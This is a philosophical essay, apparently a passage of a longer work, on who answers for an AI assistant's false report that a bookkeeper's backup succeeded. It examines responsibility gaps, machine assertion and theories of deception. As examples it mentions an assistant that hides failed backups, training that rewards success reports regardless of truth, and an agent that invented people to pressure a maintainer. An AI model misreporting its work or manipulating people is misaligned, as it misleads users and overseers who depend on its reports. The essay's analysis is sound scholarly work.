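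Porter argues that the harm is attributable to the principals because they chose to delegate, even if they had lost control of the machine by the time it acted and didn't foresee what it would do. "Attributable" means only that the harm is a basis for judging them morally. In Porter's view, whether they are also to blame depends on the decision to delegate. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they weighed only the size and likelihood of the risk and left out moral values, or if the purpose of delegating didn't justify the risk.

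This is stricter than the test of accident or negligence, as Porter acknowledges. Suppose an assistant that checks backups saves each customer ten seconds but occasionally causes one of them to lose her only copy of something. The designer may have built it with great care and still be blameworthy for building it, because saving ten seconds isn't worth that risk.

Most of Porter's examples involve physical harm. A self-driving car hits a child, debris from a missile pollutes a village's water, and a lifting robot wrenches an old man's shoulders. The example closest to deception is a research assistant called the Scholar Bot, which gives a seventeen-year-old student increasingly graphic accounts of Nazi medical experiments, and she has flashbacks for weeks. But the accounts are true, so the bot doesn't deceive her.

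Delegation is harder to use as a basis for responsibility when a machine deceives the person using it. Porter recognises two classes of principal, those who delegate tasks when they use the system and those who design, constrain and approve it. In the self-driving car case, the owner delegates the driving and the child is harmed. In the backup case, the bookkeeper both delegated the copying and was misled. It would be strange to hold her responsible for being told something false.

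This problem is more serious for Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke. They argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so its user lends it her right and takes responsibility for how the machine uses it. That makes sense if the assistant emails one of the bookkeeper's clients, falsely telling him that his records are safe. She put the assistant to work, so she owes him an answer. The argument makes much less sense when the assistant misleads her, because she can hardly have lent it permission to do that. For the report on her own screen, the relevant principal is the deployer, which assigned the assistant to tell customers how their tasks had gone.

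### What a commander controls

Porter allows responsibility to survive a loss of control. Himmelreich argues that the people in charge never lost the control that matters. In his main example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate ones. He proposes that a person controls an outcome if there is an order that the person can give such that:

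- if the person gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the person doesn't give it, the outcome occurs in none of them.

The commander doesn't control whether these soldiers die, because the drone might easily have attacked someone else or nobody. He does control whether there is a drone in the air that might attack somebody. For the designer of the assistant, the decision to release it plays the part of the order, and there are again two outcomes:

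- Particular outcome: the assistant is on the market and gives this bookkeeper a false report.
- Probabilistic outcome: the assistant is on the market and gives some customers false reports, or gives none.

The designer controls only the probabilistic outcome. This may sound like a trick, because that outcome is certain to occur once the assistant is on the market, whatever it says, so controlling the outcome amounts to controlling the release. Himmelreich has a more persuasive example, in which a killer starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer controls whether someone dies, though not which victim it is.

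A widely used assistant is more like the killer's machine than the commander's drone in this respect. Even if the assistant that does 10 million tasks a day gave a false report in only one of every 100 million, the designer should expect 36.5 false reports a year. If the reports are independent, the chance of a year without any is e^(−36.5), far below one in a trillion. By releasing the assistant, the designer makes it practically certain that somebody will get a false report. Himmelreich's argument therefore also applies to deception, and is stronger there, because few commanders launch enough drones to be sure of a mistake.

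But Himmelreich uses "responsibility" mainly to mean having to answer for a decision, rather than being to blame for it. His example is a mountain rescue. A commander sends rangers to reach an injured climber who will otherwise die, but the rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger are killed. The commander has to answer for taking the risk and may owe an apology, but Himmelreich thinks the commander is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless. If responsibility gaps are about blame, his account leaves room for one. The careful designer has to explain why it released an assistant that was sure to mislead a few dozen people a year, and if the explanation is good, nobody is to blame.

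Himmelreich also denies that the drone's commander is responsible for the particular bombing as such. He sets out three claims that can't all be true:

1. The commander has no control over the particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

He rejects the claim that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. Others keep it and reject the claim that responsibility requires control.

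### The driver who knows the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, takes that second route. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it, made a considered decision that led to it, and knew or should have known the relevant facts.
2. Matthias and Sparrow add that she must have control over events once they are under way.
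3. That addition is a mistake. A driver with epilepsy who knows that she may have a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist is responsible, although she had no control of the car at the time.
4. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon or uses a self-driving car is like this driver. He can foresee the kinds of accident that may happen, though not when or where, and he decides to go ahead.
5. One responsible person is enough to prevent a gap, so the use of autonomous AI doesn't necessarily create one.

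According to the chapter, anyone who disagrees must either show what is wrong with holding the driver responsible or find a relevant difference between her and the user of an autonomous machine.

The example doesn't quite prove that control is unnecessary. The driver had control when she got into the car, because she could have taken a bus instead. Himmelreich would say that she controlled the risk. Unlike the chapter, he holds that responsibility requires control, but on both views she is accountable for her decision to get into the car.

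The verdict also depends on how large the risk was. If the driver hadn't had a seizure for ten years and her doctor had told her she was fit to drive, far fewer people would blame her. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make this point against a similar proposal, using the example of a tourist who knows that muggers exist but isn't responsible for being mugged if she took sensible precautions. The example is imperfect, since the mugger is obviously to blame and the tourist is the victim, but they are right that knowing about a risk isn't enough for blame, as in the road builder's case. The chapter uses "responsible" to mean that a person is a candidate for punishment, and doesn't claim that punishment should always follow.

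It concedes in its conclusion that there may still be a gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. By this reasoning, someone would be responsible for a false report about a failed backup, because that is foreseeable, but perhaps not for the AISI agent inventing people to pressure a software maintainer, because that surprised the specialists running the test.

The chapter's central examples are a civilian killed by a weapon and a cyclist hit by a car, and it names the user as the most obvious culprit. Blaming the user doesn't suit deception, for the same reason that delegation didn't, as another of the chapter's examples shows. A soldier approves a strike because a faulty drone has wrongly reported that it found the right man. The chapter says that most people would hold him less responsible than if he had used a pistol, because the false information came from the drone. The bookkeeper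 is in the same position, because she wiped her laptop relying on what the assistant told her. For the argument to work for deception, the designer and the deployer have to take the driver's place. They can, since they knew that false reports happen and decided to sell the assistant anyway.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks believe that the search for someone to blame distracts people from a more urgent problem, the control gap. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when the causal control an agent exercises doesn't match the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. A self-driving car controls when it brakes but can't care about pedestrians, so it puts them at risk. If the risk is unacceptable, people have a duty to close the gap. They can do this by making the machine a moral agent, giving humans meaningful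 control over it, or using safety engineering or social control.

The standard examples are again cars and weapons, but the idea applies well to speech. The assistant largely determined what the bookkeeper believed about her files, and it had no concern of its own for whether the belief was true. The deployer's check was safety engineering meant to make up for that lack of concern.

Deception could also undermine one proposed remedy, which is to give humans the final decision. This does little good if they depend on the machine for their facts, as Sparrow's fighter pilot does.

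It is less clear that control can replace responsibility as the subject. Someone must have the duty to close control gaps, and a company that neglects this duty is blameworthy in the ordinary way. Even if the company fulfils it and reduces the risk to an acceptable level, some false reports will still get through, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to call those accidents. Their proposal is most useful before anything goes wrong, because companies can use it to identify what to fix without first settling who would be at fault.

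### Would a gap be bad?

Even if there are gaps, they may not matter much. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report that Königs (2022) finds it unclear when, if ever, gaps occur and why they would be morally important. The Cambridge chapter defends a similar doubt by examining the purpose of holding people responsible.

One purpose of holding someone responsible is to prevent the wrong from happening again. If a recruitment algorithm ignores every woman's cover letter, a programmer may be able to prevent a repetition by repairing it, whether or not anyone could fairly be punished. Another purpose is to affirm the victim's worth, which a wrongdoer has denied. The chapter argues that there are other ways to do this. When an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, for example, a funeral can express the value of his life even if nobody is responsible for his death. The chapter claims only that neither purpose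 is enough to make every gap a moral tragedy, which leaves open whether some gaps could be a problem.

Both points are weaker for deception. A programmer can repair only the faults that somebody has noticed, and while a soldier's death is hard to miss, many people who receive a false report never learn that it was false. Companies that expect blame have a reason to look for these cases, but also a reason to hide what they find. As for respect, a funeral can honor a dead soldier without anyone speaking to him, but the bookkeeper is alive and would like somebody to tell her that what she was told was false and that she was right to expect better. A company can do that without being blameworthy, but it has to accept that what the assistant says is its concern.

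Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the view that the gap is a false problem, which they call "deflationism". Their distinction between culpability and accountability gives them a good reason. Someone who has no right to blame a company may still need an explanation from it, and Königs's doubt about missing blame doesn't apply to missing explanations. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* asks how people harmed in such cases can make sense of what happened to them. By contrast, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome.

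### Blame for the release and blame for the deceit

The arguments that there is no gap are convincing when applied to the decision to release a system. If the system misleads people too often for its purpose, or the companies releasing it skipped obvious checks, the companies are blameworthy, and the system's unpredictability doesn't excuse them. If the release was reasonable, they aren't blameworthy for it, but they still have to be able to defend it.

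Being to blame for a reckless release is different from being to blame for deceiving the bookkeeper. A reckless release also wrongs customers who happen to get only true reports, because it exposes them to the same risk. The bookkeeper's complaint is that something told her in particular that her files were safe when they weren't.

Physical harm is fairly easy to trace back to a decision. A driver who takes a reckless risk and hits a cyclist has injured the cyclist, and that description leaves out nothing important. The corresponding description of the designer is that it carelessly caused a customer to believe something false. That may be a serious fault, but it isn't lying to her, just as a publisher that fails to catch a fraudulent author isn't lying to its readers. The author is the liar in that case, but in the bookkeeper's case the assistant may not be able to lie in the sense that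 deserves blame, and nobody at either company said anything to her. Löhr, another philosopher, claims that the usual arguments against a responsibility gap don't apply to speech.

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new technologies. Oimann and Tollon trace this view to P. F. Strawson, who argued that people's practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible, instead of the other way round. If so, people could come to treat an assistant's false report as the company's own, and the company would then have to answer for the deceit itself.

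Oimann and Tollon also describe the standard worry about such views, that a whole society's practices can be mistaken. If everyone began to blame small children as they blame adults, the children wouldn't become blameworthy. Strawson's followers usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting. The bookkeeper would then need to know whether it is fitting to resent a careful company for a false assurance that none of its employees gave her, and she can't determine that from the flexibility of the practice.

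## Statements for which no one can answer

The bookkeeper relied on the words "the backup is complete" because she took them as somebody's assurance. A human assistant who gave her that assurance would have to answer to her for it, even if he had made an honest mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has to answer for the AI assistant's words, and the disagreement starts with what it takes to tell someone something.

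### What a speaker takes on

People can produce a sentence without asserting it. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) mentions an actor who says on stage that he knew Yorick and a sleeper who mumbles a promise. Someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania, by contrast, commits herself to its truth. If it is false, others can accuse her of a mistake, and if she lied or had no good reason to say it, they can accuse her of something worse. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) points out that they also expect her to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, explain why she believes it, and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported.

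She owes these things to the person she is talking to. A directed duty is owed to a particular person, who has special standing to complain about a breach. Jonker (2017), in *In Defense of Directed Duties*, gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Someone who breaks it does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie. Other people may think badly of him, but she has a special claim to an apology and a special power to forgive him. Jonker argues that he has to address the apology to her because part of the injury is that he disregarded her interests, and apologising to someone else wouldn't put that right.

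A human assistant who wrongly told the bookkeeper that her files were safe would owe her an explanation for saying so. He wouldn't owe one to her clients, who have lost their records too, because he told them nothing. Similarly, a notice on a company's website admitting that some customers had received inaccurate reports wouldn't be an apology to her.

A speaker can be answerable for a false statement without being to blame for it, as a head teacher can be for a substitute's mistake. If an error on a bank's website leads a man to tell his neighbour that the bank is open on Sunday, she has no reason to resent him, but she can ask why he said it, and he would normally apologise.

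### Complaints with no address

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots leave people with statements and promises that nobody answers for. A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as stating, promising or ordering. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can make sense of what a chatbot writes only by treating it as statements, promises and other speech acts.
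2. Statements and promises normally commit the speaker to a particular hearer.
3. Nobody can appropriately hold a chatbot to such a commitment.
4. For most of what a chatbot says, nobody can hold the company or its engineers to the commitment either.
5. So a user whom a chatbot misinforms has a complaint but nobody to address it to.

Löhr thinks this gap is harder to dismiss than the gap after a crash. If a self-driving car hits someone and nobody was negligent, critics can call it an accident and stop looking for someone to blame. But a statement normally commits someone to its truth, so if nobody is committed, it is hard to see how anyone made a statement at all.

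He also says that responsibility for crashes is mostly impersonal, because the whole community can hold a reckless driver to account, whereas normally only the hearer can demand an apology for a false statement. This contrast is too sharp, because in Jonker's view drivers owe a duty of care to the pedestrian crossing the street, so a crash can breach a directed duty too. The difference is that the driver has this duty even if he has never spoken to the pedestrian, while a duty to answer for a statement exists only if somebody made the statement.

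Löhr ends with a dilemma. If chatbots don't really speak, the bookkeeper was wrong about the state of her files and also wrong to think that someone had told her about them, and companies are using chatbots to mislead people into thinking that chatbots speak. The alternative is to widen the notion of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear commitments themselves. Löhr prefers this option because he thinks that people otherwise have no language for what chatbots do.

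That reason is weak because Green and Michel supply such a language. The bright skin of an Amazonian tree frog signals that the frog is poisonous, and a mutant with the colouring but not the poison gives a false signal without lying. Likewise, a machine designed to convey the information in its sentences can "verbally signal" that information without asserting it. Widening responsibility would also give the bookkeeper little more than an apology from something that probably can't feel remorse.

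### No reason to believe it?

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) hold that machines don't assert anything and ask what this means for people who believe them. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that anyone who makes a claim takes responsibility for justifying it and for what follows from it. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper must also accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. These commitments extend to action. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grasp that this is a reason to leave, and so can't really mean it.

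Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it.
2. Only a moral agent can take that responsibility.
3. Machines aren't moral agents.
4. So machines can't assert anything, and their output gives no reason for belief unless a person accepts responsibility, or "vouches", for it.

Without a person to vouch for it, the output is "evidentially worthless". Sparrow and Flenady think people rarely notice this because somebody has already vouched for nearly every machine they use. The gap also appears in war, where they consider an AI system that routinely lists targets for soldiers to attack no less troubling than one that fires by itself.

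A thermometer seems to be a counterexample to the last step. It asserts nothing, but a reading of 39°C is a good reason to think a child has a fever. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that a manufacturer has vouched for the thermometer. But someone who finds an unlabelled one in a drawer can test it in ice water and boiling water, and then has reason to believe its readings. Sparrow and Flenady could say that she has now vouched for it herself. In that case, accepting responsibility means only that she is responsible for her own inferences, which is also true of someone who infers from footprints that a fox has been in the garden.

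Brandom himself allows for evidence of this kind. He imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red!" at red things. Someone who knows that the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell, but she can't take the parrot's word for it. Sparrow and Flenady also concede that a person may be entitled to vouch for a machine just because someone with good judgement has found it reliable over time. The machine's reliability then provides the evidence, and the person who vouches for it is answerable if the evidence misleads. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) likewise separates having grounds for an output from accepting responsibility for it, since neither supplies the other.

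How much evidence the assistant's report provides depends on how often it reports success after a failure. Suppose that one backup in 500 fails, and that the assistant always reports success when the copying has worked. If it hides a fraction *h* of the failures, the chance that a backup has failed despite a report of success is:

0.002*h* / (0.998 + 0.002*h*)

- If it hides one failure in 100, the chance is about 0.002%.
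- If it hides half of them, the chance is about 0.1%.
- If it hides all of them, the chance is 0.2%, the same as before the report.

An assistant that hides one failure in 100 provides good evidence even if nobody vouches for its reports. If an assistant reports success whatever the log shows, its reports are as worthless as readings from a thermometer stuck at 37°C, even if the deployer's chief executive vouches for each one.

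However, Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs people get from conversational AI are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based. One reason is that instrument-based beliefs come from signs and indicators, such as a gauge reading, whereas a chatbot's user, like the bookkeeper, understands a sentence in ordinary language. Language models learn such sentences from text by people who often took responsibility for what they wrote. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the artifacts of testimony but not the standing of a speaker who assumes responsibility. The bookkeeper had no record of how the assistant performed on failed backups and believed it because it sounded like someone who had checked.

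*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) also draws on Brandom. It places all commitment and accountability in a conversation with a language model on the human side, however capable the model is, but leaves open which human has to answer. The bookkeeper was the only person in her conversation, and she needs someone else to complain to.

### Why the assistant can't answer for itself

Language models may be unable to assert for a reason that doesn't depend on moral agency. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for anything that asserts. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those it interacts with must be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain, a sanction in this sense requires that:

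- hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to this;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on their ratings may make it sensitive to their opinion. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility can't be bad for a system with no interests. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it is implausible that anyone has sanctioned it or that its readings are assertions. The accounting software may have a similar thumbs-down button. If enough bookkeepers press it, the designer may retrain the model, but the assistant loses nothing it cares about.

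The assistant may also fail the requirement of having the function of describing things. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model trained for correctness may have this function. But if training rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true, it is doubtful that the words "the backup is complete" had that function.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion by a moral argument. Normal assertion depends on a kind of respect for the hearer, a disposition to get things right for her. Anyone who shows this respect deserves it in return. People don't owe it to current language models, so the models can't be showing it. The argument won't persuade someone who thinks people may owe machines some respect. But an assistant that learned to please its graders seems to lack the disposition to get things right for the bookkeeper.

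Williams and Bayne take the objections to chatbot assertion seriously, but they think a flat denial overlooks that chatbots, unlike thermometers, can defend, explain and retract what they have said. So they propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how people develop the ability to assert. This may describe the assistant's report well, but it doesn't give the bookkeeper anyone to complain to, whereas people can complain to the parent when a small child says something false on an errand.

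### Speaking on a company's behalf

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) compares machine speech to an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to the shop for whole wheat flour. She chooses the words and the brand, but she is acting for him, and anyone who wants to know why she bought that flour should ask Bart. A machine can similarly speak for a person or company, called its principal. A proxy assertion is a statement that the machine produces but that counts as made by the principal.

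The machine still contributes something of its own. The designer of a thermometer knows what it will show at any given temperature, but perhaps nobody had considered the driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk before Google's software composed them. Nickel therefore divides the author's role between the machine, which supplies the words, and the principal, who is responsible for their force, meaning their status as a statement or a promise. The proxy view thus already allows for Löhr's point that engineers don't control a chatbot's particular sentences.

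Nickel thinks responsibility for a machine's words may lie with a person, a company or nobody, and that law and convention partly determine which. He imagines an airline that disowns tickets because the automated system that sold them had missed a price rise. Companies have since tried similar arguments in court.

Green and Michel add that a machine speaks for its principal only if it stays within the principal's commitments. If a state taxes income at 6% and a resident earned $50,000, the state is committed to demanding $3,000. A tax collector who writes to demand that amount speaks for the state, and a machine could do the same.

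This limit must concern the kind of statement that the principal has assigned to the proxy, not whether the statement is correct. If it required correctness, a letter that mistakenly demanded $5,000 wouldn't be the state's statement, because the tax code doesn't commit the state to demanding that sum. Principals would then never have to answer for their proxies' mistakes. Green and Michel can't mean this, because they say that a tax collector who falsified the figures would have lied on the state's behalf.

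On that reading, the deployer asserted that the backup was complete, because it had put the assistant in its product to tell customers how their tasks had gone. It owes the bookkeeper its grounds for the statement and an apology because the statement was false. The designer supplied the model through which the deployer spoke, but told her nothing. If the assistant had given her its opinion of a film, the deployer could reasonably disown that opinion, since it never assigned the assistant to review films. The deployer also passes the test of sanctions, which the assistant fails, because the deployer loses customers when it loses credibility.

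Williams and Bayne object that proxies usually have a clear principal, as Lisa does, and that chatbots typically don't. This is a serious problem for general-purpose chatbots, which will discuss almost anything with almost anyone, but much less serious when a company gives an assistant a particular job.

The deployer might reply that its terms of service include a warning about mistakes. Speakers can limit their commitment to a statement, but they normally do it in the statement itself, as in "I think it worked, but check the log". A warning on another page doesn't turn a flat statement into a guess. It also wouldn't be enough for the support desk to cite the assistant as its source. Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, would call that an excuse and not a justification.

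### A product that is still learning

Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions but thinks it fails for chatbots that adapt to their users. His examples use Alexa 2.0, an imaginary successor to Amazon's assistant. According to its manual, Alexa makes mistakes at first and may need a year to learn a customer's preferences, and customers must use it for at least a year before they can return it.

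| What Alexa does | Does Amazon answer for it? | Löhr's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orders chocolate, but socks arrive | Yes | The customer's contract is with Amazon, and Alexa only mediates |
| Makes racist remarks | Yes | Amazon is in control of fixing the problem |
| Says the sun is shining when it isn't | No | Alexa is still learning, and the engineers don't control what it says |
| Fails to turn on the oven at six | No | The device isn't defective, and a technician can't make it learn |
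| Promises to buy a new product and doesn't | No, if the program is working properly | Amazon can't find out why Alexa failed to buy it |

The excuse that Alexa is still learning lets Amazon off too easily. Alexa may have to learn from a customer that he is vegan, but it can get the weather without him, and Amazon could have tested Alexa's weather reports before selling it. Amazon also chose to sell a product that would still be learning while customers used it. If a pharmacy's trainee tells a customer the wrong dose, the pharmacy can't excuse itself just by saying that she is still learning.

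Löhr concedes that Amazon becomes liable if the errors continue for months after Alexa should have learned, but he describes this as liability for a defective product, not for anything Alexa said. On this view, the bookkeeper would have to wait until the assistant had misled her repeatedly, and even then her complaint would be about the product, not the report that caused her to lose the files.

His argument also relies too heavily on control. He may be right that it makes no sense to resent a company for a sentence it couldn't control, but people can be committed to things they don't control. A manufacturer that guarantees its kettles for two years has to answer for each one that breaks, though it can't tell which ones will. If a departure board sends passengers to the wrong platform, the railway owes them an apology even if nobody could have prevented the fault. Likewise, the customer can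 hold Amazon to Alexa's broken promise without knowing why Alexa failed, provided that Amazon put Alexa there to take such orders.

The excuse does not apply to the backup assistant if its model, like most, stopped learning at release. An error at the end of a log also means the same thing in every office.

Löhr is more convincing about casual conversation. When Alexa misreads a cinema listing and says it will be more careful in future, it would be odd to take this as a promise from Amazon, so either no one answers for the promise or no promise was made.

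Green and Michel define lying as asserting something that one doesn't believe. If the deployer asserted that the backup was complete, then by that definition it lied to the bookkeeper, because nobody there had any belief about this particular backup. But it would also be lying to every customer whose backup really was complete, which can't be right.

Nickel has a better test for machines that speak for others. He imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass the retailer's shops. The directions are insincere because the engineers deliberately made them differ from what the system is supposed to say. In the version of the backup case where both companies were careful, nobody did anything like this. The deployer told the bookkeeper something false and has to answer to her for it, but it didn't lie to her. If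 the deployer had known that the assistant hid failures and had left it that way, it would be harder to say whether the deployer had lied.

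## What makes human deception wrong, and what remains when a machine deceives

The deployer has to answer to the bookkeeper for a false statement, but it didn't lie to her, and it isn't obvious that anyone wronged her in the way a liar does. Philosophers have given several accounts of that wrong, nearly all with human deceivers in mind, so applying them to an AI assistant means extending them.

Two comparisons help to separate the deception from its consequences. In the first, a human assistant who wants to go home early tells the bookkeeper that her backup is complete, though he knows that the copying has failed. He seems to wrong her even if she loses nothing. In the second, the AI assistant gives the same false report to a florist, who has a second copy of her files and never finds out that the report was false. She loses nothing and no person lied to her, so if something wrong happened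 to her, it must be the machine's deception itself.

### Using a person

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. Kant thinks people must never treat one another merely as means, and that this man treats the lender that way. People use bus drivers and bank clerks every day without wronging them, but the lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing.

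Christine Korsgaard explains in *The Right to Lie* (1986) why deception is wrong, using the example of a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. If the lender knew the promise was false, he might refuse or give the money as a gift, but he would not hand it over because of the promise. Deception works only while the victim doesn't know about it, so he has no chance to accept or refuse it. On Korsgaard's reading, a liar treats another person's reason as a tool.

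The human assistant does this to leave early. If both companies were careful, nothing similar happened, because the bookkeeper's false belief served neither company's purposes. But Kant's test also applies to the decision to sell the assistant. Customers can agree to that if the company tells them how often false reports get through, much as patients agree to an operation with known risks. A company that hid the rate for fear of losing customers would fail the test, even if nobody there wanted any customer to be wrong about her files. That would be an ordinary human deception about the product, and it would wrong the florist as much as the bookkeeper.

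### Trust and sincere speech

Other philosophers think deceivers betray a trust they have invited. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Her example is Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier says, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. A liar does let people down, because he has asked them to take his word.

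Unlike Kant's neighbours, the bookkeeper was invited to rely on the assistant, since the deployer put it in the product so that customers would rely on its reports. But invited trust can fail without betrayal. A friend who promises to feed a cat and breaks her leg on the way hasn't betrayed the cat's owner, because betrayal requires some disloyalty or indifference in the person trusted. If the deployer was careful, the bookkeeper can complain that she was invited to rely on something that failed her, which is a weaker complaint than one of betrayal.

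In *Speech Matters* (2014), Seana Shiffrin distinguishes the wrong of lying from the wrong of deceiving. People can't look into one another's minds, so they need sincere statements to learn what others think. A liar misuses this source of knowledge by presenting something as his belief when it isn't. A witness can therefore lie without deceiving anyone, if everyone in court knows he doesn't believe what he says.

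This account depends more heavily on the speaker's mind than any other. If the assistant has no beliefs, its report can't misrepresent them. Shiffrin's concern might still extend to machines. If people receive huge numbers of sentences that look sincere but express nobody's belief, they may find it harder to rely on sincere speech. That would damage a shared practice, but it wouldn't wrong the bookkeeper in particular.

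Shiffrin's later account of deception is less demanding. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, explain that on her view someone can deceive either by intentionally leading another person into a false belief or by leading them into one through failing in a duty to take care over what they come to believe. In her example, an advertisement for the painkiller Anacin-3 said that hospitals recommended acetaminophen, the drug it contained, more than any other pain reliever. Readers tended to conclude that hospitals preferred the brand. Shiffrin counts the advertisement as negligent and wrongful deception even if the advertiser didn't intend readers to draw that conclusion.

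By this standard, a deployer that never compared its assistant's reports with the logs has deceived the bookkeeper, but a careful deployer has not. On Shiffrin's account, unintended deception is always wrong. Fehige and Wessels ask why, since she accepts both that deception can be unintended and that it can be permissible. They change her example so that the advertiser discovered the drug's benefits and enjoys spreading the word, while the readers have no interest in the subject and will never act on their mistake. If the original advertisement deceived its readers, this one seems to as well, but publishing it isn't wrong. Deception without wrongdoing is therefore at least conceivable, and the careful companies' false report might be another example.

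### Choices, desires and harm

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok considers deception from the perspective of the person deceived. People who discover a lie resent that they couldn't choose on the best information available. Bok compares deceit with violence because both can make people act against their will. The bookkeeper thought she was choosing to wipe a laptop whose files were safe elsewhere, but that choice wasn't open to her.

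Tarsney's test for manipulation parallels his test for deception. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the hearer towards an option that she would regard as worse if she had all the available information and enough time to think. If the bookkeeper would otherwise have kept the laptop, the assistant's report manipulated her in this sense. But a misprinted timetable can manipulate travellers in the same sense, and nobody thinks a misprint violates their freedom. Victims of a lie resent that the liar decided for them what they would do. They can't make that complaint about a misprint, and perhaps they can't make it about the assistant either.

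Fehige and Wessels offer the account that depends least on the deceiver's mind. They set aside how a false belief came about and ask what is wrong with causing one:

1. A person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of her desires, meaning the things she wants for their own sake.
2. A desire is fulfilled if what she wants is the case, whether or not she knows it.
3. Most people, most of the time, want not to have false beliefs.
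4. Someone who has a false belief that she wants not to have is therefore worse off, even if the belief has no further effects.
5. If there is a duty to promote welfare or avoid harm, causing a false belief is often directly wrong.

Fehige and Wessels illustrate the second step with a dying woman, Mary, who makes someone promise to publish her novel. If only her feelings mattered, a convincing but broken promise would be as good for her as a kept one. They argue that she wants the novel published, not just to believe that it will be. The florist similarly wants to be right about her files, so on this account the false report made her slightly worse off, even though she lost nothing and never found out.

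Fehige and Wessels accept that a false belief does no direct harm to someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They say that valuing truth regardless of what anyone wants would turn it into an idol. A more serious difficulty is their claim that it matters little whether the desire is to avoid false beliefs or to have true ones, because the difference matters a lot in the bookkeeper's case. Before the report, she didn't know whether the copying had worked, so any desire she had for a true belief about it was already frustrated. Only a desire not to have a false belief explains why the report left her worse off than silence would have.

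The account also does not show that a careful company acted wrongly. Fehige and Wessels hold that people ought to bring about as much value as they can, and that value depends on everyone's welfare. A company that released a very useful and rarely mistaken assistant may have done that, even though some customers ended up with false beliefs.

The simplest account is that deception is wrong because it causes harm. Losing her files harms the bookkeeper just as much if nobody deceived her on purpose. But she could have suffered the same loss by spilling coffee on the laptop, so this harm isn't specific to deception.

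| What is wrong with deceiving someone | Does it depend on the deceiver's mind? | What is left if both companies were careful |
|---|---|---|
| Using a person merely as a means (Kant, Korsgaard) | Yes | Nothing, if customers knew the risk |
| Betraying invited trust | Yes | Reliance that the deployer invited and that failed her |
| Misusing sincere speech (Shiffrin) | Yes | Perhaps damage to a shared practice |
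| Taking too little care over what others believe (Shiffrin) | Not on intention, but someone must be careless | Nothing |
| Interfering with choice (Bok) | Partly | A choice made on false information |
| Frustrating the desire not to have false beliefs (Fehige and Wessels) | No | The false belief itself |
| Causing harm | No | The lost files |

If an account of why deception is wrong still finds something substantially bad when a machine deceives, the same thing would be present in an honest human mistake. The accounts that explain why a lie is worse than a mistake depend on the liar's mind. A theory of machine deception can therefore easily explain what was bad for the bookkeeper, but it will struggle to explain why it was bad in the way a lie is.

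### Starting from the person deceived

Some philosophers who write about robots start with the deceived person. People with dementia sometimes come to believe that a toy doll is a real baby, although its manufacturer didn't intend this. Anyone who calls this deception has to judge it by something other than the manufacturer's intentions, and the obvious alternative is its effects.

*How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) describes an argument of this sort by Sharkey and Sharkey about childcare robots. They think deception becomes harmful when it lures a child into a false relationship with a robot or leads parents to overestimate the robot's abilities. They don't think it is harmful in itself, since a puppeteer also creates an illusion. By that reasoning, the bookkeeper has a complaint because the report led her to wipe her laptop, but the florist has none.

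In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, Judith Simon also includes unintended deception in her definition, because deception does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it, intent is hard to establish, and a broader definition makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She compares deception with discrimination. The doctrine of disparate treatment requires an intent to discriminate, while under disparate impact it is enough that a practice affects groups differently.

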